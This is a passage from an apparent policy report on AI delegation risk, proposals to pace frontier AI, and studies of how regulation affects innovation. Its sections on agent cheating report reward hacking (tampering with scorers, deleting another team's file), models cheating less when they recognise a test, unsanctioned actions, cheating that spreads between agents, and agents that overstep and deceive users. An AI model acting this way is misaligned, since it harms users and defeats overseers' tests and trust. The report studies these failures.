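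Some of the lost ability was probably useful, because security staff need to find the same flaws that attackers do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the rest of Moonshot's announcement is mostly a list of benchmark gains, so the removal didn't stop the model from improving at other work. The model might have improved more with the material included.

How much safety measures reduce a model's usefulness depends on how the company distributes it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability. People who download a model can remove such blocks, so an open-weight developer has more reason to remove the ability itself. Companies have also withheld whole models after safety tests, which a later section covers.

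### How often agents cheat in tests

The delegation example needs a failure rate, and in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing one part of it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating, such as by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

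| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If every instance of cheating led to a $1,000 failure, an unchecked task would cost between $17 and $83 on average, so the firm couldn't tell whether checks were worth buying.

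The rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, so developers can reduce cheating a lot between versions. A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads.

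Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. It funds the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which may be a conflict of interest.

These rates can't replace the guesses in Pinter's model, because they measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats, while the model's input is the share of capacity the agent diverts. They also leave out honest mistakes, which cost a firm money too.

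### Why test rates are not rates in ordinary use

A test of cheating has to give the agent a chance to cheat, and many ordinary tasks may not. Results also vary with the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan found equal cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On another benchmark, with environments designed to encourage cheating, Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent, according to the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

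The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Without a warning, the models cheated 33 percent of the time. When the prompt listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. In the delegation example, that drop alone would make unchecked AI work cheaper than a person's work.

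Some cheating also goes undetected. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures on cheating in agent tests show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. In one environment, peralice found that adding a sentence describing it as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These were quick experiments, which peralice calls tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being in a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.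 If models cheat less when they recognise a test, tests will underestimate how often they cheat in normal use.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. An ordinary customer would use a model with those safeguards on, and probably for less hazardous work.

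Most tests study one agent at a time, while firms increasingly use teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The share that cheated was 94 percent when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A firm that relied on single-agent tests could therefore badly underestimate how often agents cheat in teams, and rejecting one cheat might not stop other agents from cheating.

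Reports from ordinary use avoid the artificial setting but don't show how often failures occur. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some form of deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports. A language model classified about 79 percent of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent as causing severe harm. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, and neither collection counts the tasks that went well. A firm would have to keep its own count of tasks, failures and losses to know which row of the delegation table applied to it.

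## A calibrated model of slowing frontier AI, and the dispute over doing it

Safety research takes time as well as compute, and models keep improving while researchers study them. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping development.

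### What the proposals would limit

In August 2026, a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options:

| Option | What it would limit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All training of stronger models | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Compute minimums | Compute left over for building stronger models | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Auditors must check what companies do with their compute |
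| Older models for AI research | How much AI speeds up AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must recognise when a model is doing AI research |
| Risk threshold | The danger each company creates | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Assessors must put a number on the risk |

The group suggests starting with the simplest option and moving down the list, but using only one of the middle two. It wants companies to publish what they do with their safety compute because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on stronger models. A company that secretly used this compute to build stronger models would then have to share its discoveries with competitors. The government would adjust the minimums as it measured how capable models had become, much like the adaptive speed limit described earlier.

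The group thinks a well-run risk threshold would be the best option because it slows a company only when slowing reduces danger. The example threshold is still very permissive. It would allow a one-in-a-hundred chance each month of humanity permanently losing control of its future, while US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

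The first reason is open to dispute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this speeds up capabilities.

Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous agents from the models of that time. He thinks current models are far more useful to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

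In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### How Gan's model works

These proposals promise to limit danger without causing too much delay. Gan tested whether a regulator could guarantee both, using the model introduced earlier of a company dividing up its compute. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the rate

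*dF*/*dt* = *p*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is the company's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it spends on building stronger models. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed. The term *p*(*F*) rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, at the rate

*dS*/*dt* = *a* × 0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

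where *s* is the share of compute spent on safety research and *a* is safety productivity, which nobody has measured. At a productivity of 1 and the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes about 8 percent of all later danger. Spending all compute on safety makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The hazard rate combines the state and step hazards explained earlier:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt*] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

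Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard, and *e*<sup>−*S*</sup> is the fraction of danger that remains after safety research. The total hazard over the period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

Without regulation, the company uses 50 percent of its compute to build stronger models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Progress is slow at first and then very fast, so capability reaches the halfway point only in month 15, and three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

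### Whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay

In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or roughly a 5 percent monthly chance of catastrophe. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe within about 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all compute going to safety and a productivity of 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. If it were 0.5, the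 research would take over 34 months, and no rule could both keep the hazard under the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

That minimum leaves no compute for building the stronger models. Gan's workable policy, which he calls learn-then-replay, devotes all compute to safety research for the first year. The company then follows its original model development schedule, one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match its original research speed with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety.

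This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the unregulated scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

Customers would get no AI services for 30 months, a loss of 13 percent of the value of services over five years. After that, they would get the same services as without the rule, because the model doesn't count capability gains beyond the top-expert level. The loss is temporary, unlike the permanent gap in the earlier example of a one-year delay, but firms that had reorganised around AI would still face a severe shock.

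If the regulator knew that safety productivity was at least 1, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then put 21 percent of its compute into stronger models, 40 percent into safety and 39 percent into serving customers. This would reduce the value of services by 4.1 percent over five years, but by about half over the first two, and leave an 8 percent risk. Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore greatly reduce the value lost to pacing.

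A milder rule could increase the supply of AI services at first. Gan's version of the compute minimums leaves customers 67 percent of compute instead of 45 percent. By the model's formulas, customers would initially get services worth about 22 percent more than without the rule. After about 11 months they would get less than without it, because the unregulated company's models would improve faster, and by month 18 they would get about half as much.

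### Why early pauses do more than late ones

A pause gives researchers time to learn, but people remain exposed to the existing model in the meantime. If the company continues on its original path afterwards, the benefit of one month's pause is approximately

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the knowledge gained that month, *A* is the total hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of the current model. At the start, with the usual safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. By month 15, less danger lies ahead and the current model is much more dangerous, so the benefit falls to about 0.036. It becomes negative just before month 16.

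The result depends on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half of the knowledge faded over the period and safety research became three times as productive, the best time to begin a year-long pause would be month 9. The final risk would then be 27 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent from pausing immediately. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

Gan also compared the AI Futures Project's options, including a second version of the pause that moves research compute to safety. Each option delays some level of capability by up to a year:

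| Rule | Risk in the main scenario | Risk if safety research is a quarter as productive | Risk if its productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Compute minimums | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 56% |
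| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | Over 99% | 10% |

The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. The table shows how much the value of a late delay depends on safety research becoming more productive. The monthly ceiling is the best rule in the table if that happens, but the worst if safety research is weak throughout, because it then keeps dangerous models in use for longer.

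The ceiling does poorly in the main scenario partly because Gan's simulated company slows down only when it reaches the limit. Learn-then-replay stays within the same ceiling at the same productivity and leaves a risk of only 2 percent. A monthly ceiling doesn't limit how many months a company spends close to it, so the total risk depends heavily on how the company complies.

If safety research achieved nothing, the compute minimums would raise the risk by about 5 points. An early one-year pause would lower it by about 5 points, because the company would have more compute afterwards and would pass through the dangerous levels faster. But if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, a rush after the pause could raise the risk instead.

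### What lower risk estimates change

The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments: the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk, the three companies and the year of permitted delay. The group also estimated that a system of risk assessments could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan derived the productivity of 1 from that guess by treating the system as a one-year pause and finding the value that would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

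Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and the researchers' medians of 5 to 10 percent mentioned earlier. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the minimum productivities stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 because the ceiling fell in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month, the same formula would lower the 0.57 minimum to about 0.35 for a 25 percent risk and 0.11 for a 5 percent risk.

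The case for accepting the loss of services would also be weaker if the full-speed risk were 5 percent. Under learn-then-replay with the proportionally lower ceiling, customers would lose the same 13 percent of services, but the policy could remove at most 5 points of risk.

A slower transition would increase the loss. If it lasted 36 months without regulation, the version of learn-then-replay that gives customers nothing would lose 43 percent of services over five years.

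### Whether companies would slow down without a rule

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put three competing companies into the same model. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of becoming the market leader.

A single authority maximising the companies' joint value would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.0025. A competing company would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it bears only a third of the danger it creates and could lose the lead. The competing companies therefore finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, while the joint plan takes 69 months and has a 6 percent risk. Limiting the joint plan to at most a year longer than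 the race would raise its risk to 47 percent.

Gan set the value of being first so that the companies in the model would race at the assumed speed. The model can therefore explain a race, but it isn't evidence that real companies are in one. It also implies that one company holding back achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

Requiring more safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race. When every company in Gan's model had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the companies raised the share they spent on stronger models from 50 to 75 percent by taking compute from customers. The risk fell only to 54 percent. This supports the AI Futures Project's proposal to set a minimum share of compute for customers too. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is weak for the same reason, since it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed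 of development.

In Gan's model, increasing the number of companies from two to four also shortens the race from 28 months to less than 15 and raises the risk from 53 percent to 81 percent. Gan reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn likewise found that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

Companies might still restrain one another without a government rule. In Gan's model, each company chooses its research share once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and continually adjust their speed. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

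If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't be an equilibrium, but having the leader wait for safety to catch up can be. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect. Consider a case where profits grow 20 percent a year when both firms race, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. By the model's formulas, racing would have to carry a risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year before the firms earned more by staying at the safe level. Self-interested firms could therefore accept a risk that most people would consider far too high.

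Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress. If a firm learns about its competitor's model only after release, the competitor can build a larger lead before anyone responds. This is a reason to want evaluators inside companies, even if the companies intend to cooperate.

### If a foreign rival keeps going

Critics of domestic limits worry that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. China might also adopt limits of its own, and the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. If they slowed down while improving security,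 their lead could even grow.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in 12 months, but Gan chose the rival's speed to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the result isn't independent support for that estimate. If the rival had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

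Some rules that make the leading country's own AI safer can increase the danger to the world. In Gan's model, the monthly ceiling and the rule on older models do this. Both cause delay late in the period, when the rival can catch up with the leader at a high level of capability. The compute minimums spread the delay more evenly.

### Checking that an agreement holds

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement between the United States and China that would pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040. If both countries paused, neither would have to fall behind, but each would have a reason to cheat, so inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

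Gan found that checking gets harder during such a pause because compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats can catch up faster and leave the other less time to respond. In the example, the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 months after two years. The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive in month 19, when catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months.

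| Change to the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

None of these comes close to five years. A long pause would probably need either both cheaper monitoring and the shared safety research, or a limit on compute growth. Gan assumes how much the agreement is worth to each country, so the exact dates mean little. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

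### Open-weight models

Withholding a model's weights delays only the people who can't get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a case in which well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have one. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have increased access more among defenders than among attackers.

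Release could still be the worse choice, because less skilled attackers might have no substitute and would gain almost the full benefit of it. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and each was best under some assumptions. The acquisition times are illustrative, so a regulator would need estimates for the particular model and danger.

Openness could also slow the race. In Gan's model of competing companies, if every company published all its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the joint pace. Actual releases come late, leave out private research, and help foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project therefore wants American companies to publish only their safety research until there is an international agreement.

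### Who gains, and who should decide

Some critics suspect that the companies calling for limits would profit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which is ahead in the race and was preparing to go public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and evaluators on much lower pay would eventually apply to work there. Bank supervisors can do a similar job because the government requires banks to accept them.

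Amodei has answered part of this by asking governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and by proposing a law. That would give the evaluators legal backing but wouldn't settle who pays them. The AI Futures Project's support for similar limits suggests that the idea doesn't depend on Anthropic's interests, but such limits can still protect the leading companies. If every company had to limit research on stronger models to 5 percent of its compute, the company with the most compute would still do the most research. Gan's finding that fewer competitors make the race safer could also suit the leaders, and it doesn't account for the higher prices and weaker services that customers might get with less competition.

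Howell (2026) argues in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should find their own solutions instead of leaving the problem to politicians. Fudenberg and Koh's results give this some support if companies believe the danger is high and can see what their competitors are doing. But Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that democratic processes should determine the pace, not any one company or interest group.

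Leaving the decision to a government also creates risks. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, and that companies would press assessors to report low risks. Compute minimums apply equally to every frontier company, so political abuse would be easier to spot. People who distrust both the government and the companies therefore have reason to prefer compute minimums, even if a well-run risk threshold would do more for safety.

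## Studies of what regulation did to innovation and AI use

Ordinary regulation may determine how far frontier models spread, whoever sets the pace of their development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this in November 2026 at a conference held by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity that will advise the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh. According to *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026), Andreessen contrasted fast-changing industries such as technology and media with health care, education and housing, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". If he is right, regulation would limit both job losses from AI and productivity gains.

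Regulation may not have caused the slow progress in those sectors. Health care and education depend heavily on human time, so Baumol's cost disease would hold them back even without regulation. Regulation also hasn't kept AI out of them entirely. At the same conference, Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments save some doctors two to four hours a day. This is one executive's account, and it concerns paperwork, which the law probably restricts less than diagnosis.

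To separate a rule's effect from other influences, many researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated region with the change in an unregulated one. If investment falls by 10 percent in the regulated region and rises by 5 percent in the unregulated one, they attribute the whole gap of 15 percentage points to the rule. This is correct only if investment would have changed by the same percentage in both regions without the rule.

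### Venture investment after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies can do with the personal data of people in the European Union. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the law took effect, the number of EU deals per month fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The average amount raised per deal fell by 33.8 percent, according to DCI, a research group that helped fund the work.

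The pattern across firms fits the explanation. The relative fall was about 31 percent for ventures that depended heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. It was also larger for companies that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses. Part of the burden came from uncertainty, because young companies often didn't know what the law required and had to wait for the large platforms to decide how to comply.

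The main doubt is about the comparison. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* describes EU deals as flat from 2017 to 2018, while deals in the United States and elsewhere rose by about 50 percent. The estimate therefore measures growth that Europe missed, and anything else that raised American investment in 2018 would make GDPR look more harmful than it was. Investors who moved their money from Europe to America would also distort the result. Suppose each has 100 deals a month, and GDPR leads investors to move 10 from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America has 110. Europe's deals have fallen 18 percent relative to America's, although Europe lost only 10 percent and the worldwide total did not change. A study that uses the receiving country as its comparison counts this leakage twice, as a loss in Europe and as a gain in America.

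In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem by adding a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't, because a general boom in American venture capital should affect both. They found that financing rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the other groups.

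The evidence that GDPR discouraged foreign investors is stronger than the evidence that it reduced overall funding for European startups. In an earlier draft, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent. Deals by European investors fell by an estimated 13 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. American investors also became more likely to join deals alongside Europeans, which offset some of the loss. None of these studies measured whether the missing companies would have succeeded.

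### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the entry of new apps by 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues had no unregulated group to compare with, because GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based. Their estimates therefore rest mostly on timing, and Google was changing its store at the same time. According to a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. By the response's figures, the store lost about 600,000 apps by the end of April 2018, before GDPR took effect,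 and another 750,000 between mid-May and October. The early losses are hard to reconcile with Janßen and colleagues' theory, in which existing apps leave only once the law applies. Apple's store had no similar drop. Its number of apps stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018 and fell only from 2.03 to 1.96 million by the third.

The evidence on entry is more convincing. On Apple's store, which had no such purge, new apps also fell by about half between mid-2017 and late 2018. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These answers support the view that the requirements reduced entry, but they don't suggest a reduction as large as half. Something else that affected both stores, such as market saturation, could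 explain part of the fall.

The loss of new apps can matter more than the closure of existing ones, because most apps that close have few users. If nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, halving the number of launches also halves the number of successful apps. Janßen and colleagues tested this and found that the number of apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as entry did. They estimated that consumers lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. This estimate comes from a model in which entry stays low permanently, and it excludes privacy improvements that users don't notice.

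### French firms just below 50 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees face much heavier labour regulation than smaller ones. A firm with 48 employees that invents something useful may need to hire, and the cost of reaching 50 employees makes the invention worth less to it. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study how regulation affects invention, measured mainly through patents. The data cover more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the technology policy institute ITIF (2021).

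The share of firms that innovate drops just below the threshold. This could simply be because unambitious firms choose to stay small, so Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen also studied how firms reacted when demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. Firms normally innovate more when their market grows, but those just below the threshold increased their innovation much less.

They then used a model to estimate that the regulation lowered innovation across the whole country by about 5.4 percent, with a loss to people equivalent to 2.2 percent of their consumption. Four fifths of the loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from firms staying small or never starting. The evidence near the threshold is strong, but the national figures depend on the model being right about firms far from the threshold.

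The loss of innovation was confined to minor improvements. Firms near the threshold were as likely as others to produce radical inventions, and those inventions more often saved labour. An invention has to be valuable to justify crossing the threshold, and a labour-saving one can let a firm grow without crossing it. Rules that make employees more expensive could therefore speed up automation while reducing innovation overall.

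### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and allowed it back in late April after OpenAI responded. This is a rare case of a democratic government suddenly removing a widely used AI tool. Three studies used records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring or similar countries.

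Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italy's ChatGPT ban cut programmers' output by about half. Their larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that draft and found no overall effect. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for the whole ban and found a moderate loss.

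| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time after the ban began | 2 working days for the main result | 4 working days | 4 weeks, plus 4 weeks after it ended |
| Main result | Software releases down about 50% | No significant overall change | Coding activity down 6.4% |
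| Less experienced users | Mixed results | More active | Largest loss of output |

The 50 percent figure came from a single measure, software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The chance that such a user released a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 percent. Broader measures of these users' coding showed no significant change, and releases recovered within days.

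The 2024 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss. Its margin of error runs from about a 4 percent fall to about a 9 percent rise in the chance that a user did some coding on a given day. Users did close fewer reported problems, a fairly routine task.

The studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that users with newer accounts were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. They suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. In research they cite, 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. But Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' output suffered most, and argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. They also found that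 programmers took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less often during the ban. Most of the harm from learning less would not be measurable during such a short interruption.

The longer study is better evidence of what a lasting ban would do, though neither study measures this well. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and many could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Searches for these networks jumped in Italy after the ban. Because only Italy imposed a ban, anything else that affected Italian programmers that month could be mistaken for an effect of the ban. Counts of public activity are also weak evidence of how useful the code was.

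A similar ban today would probably have a larger effect than these results show, because AI agents now do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in early 2023. But people could still switch to another product if only one were banned. A rule that removed every comparable tool would do more harm than the Italian ban did, and no study has measured how much.

### Estimates for the whole economy

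The estimate mentioned at the start, that regulation took 0.8 points a year off American growth, is a much larger claim than any in these studies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* takes it from a 2020 paper by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto. They counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations, matched the counts to 22 industries, and used a growth model to calculate how the economy would have developed if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

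The model has to estimate how the United States would have grown if it had stopped adding rules in 1980, because no one can observe that. If its assumptions about how industries invest and invent are wrong, its estimate of the cost of regulation will be wrong too, and small yearly errors add up over three decades. Growth can also influence regulation, since legislators may write rules for an industry because it is growing fast or because it is in trouble. Measuring regulation by word count gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a ban, and growth figures leave out most of what rules protect, such as health.

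If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year and growth fell in proportion to innovation, the 5.4 percent loss of innovation in the French study would reduce growth by about 0.08 points. That is a tenth of Coffey and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 points. Both estimates could be right, because the French one covers one set of labour rules and theirs covers all federal regulation. But to lose 0.8 points of growth, a country would need about ten sets of rules that each reduced innovation as much as the French ones.

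Tomić and Dragičević (2026) also found almost no economy-wide effect from regulation in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*. They used data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to study why the EU spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States. Regulation explained 1.7 percent of the gap, and the margin of error included zero. Differences in industry, public research funding and fragmented capital markets explained far more.

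This estimate has similar weaknesses. It measures regulation with a general index of product market rules, which wasn't designed to capture laws on data or AI. The shares attributed to each factor add up to more than 150 percent, so the factors overlap and the method can't cleanly separate them. Strict regulation might also be one reason Europe has fewer high-tech companies, in which case the method would attribute some of regulation's effect to industry. Estimates of regulation's effect range from a fifth of national output to almost nothing, so they give little basis for predicting what AI rules will do to growth.

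### When rules change what people invent

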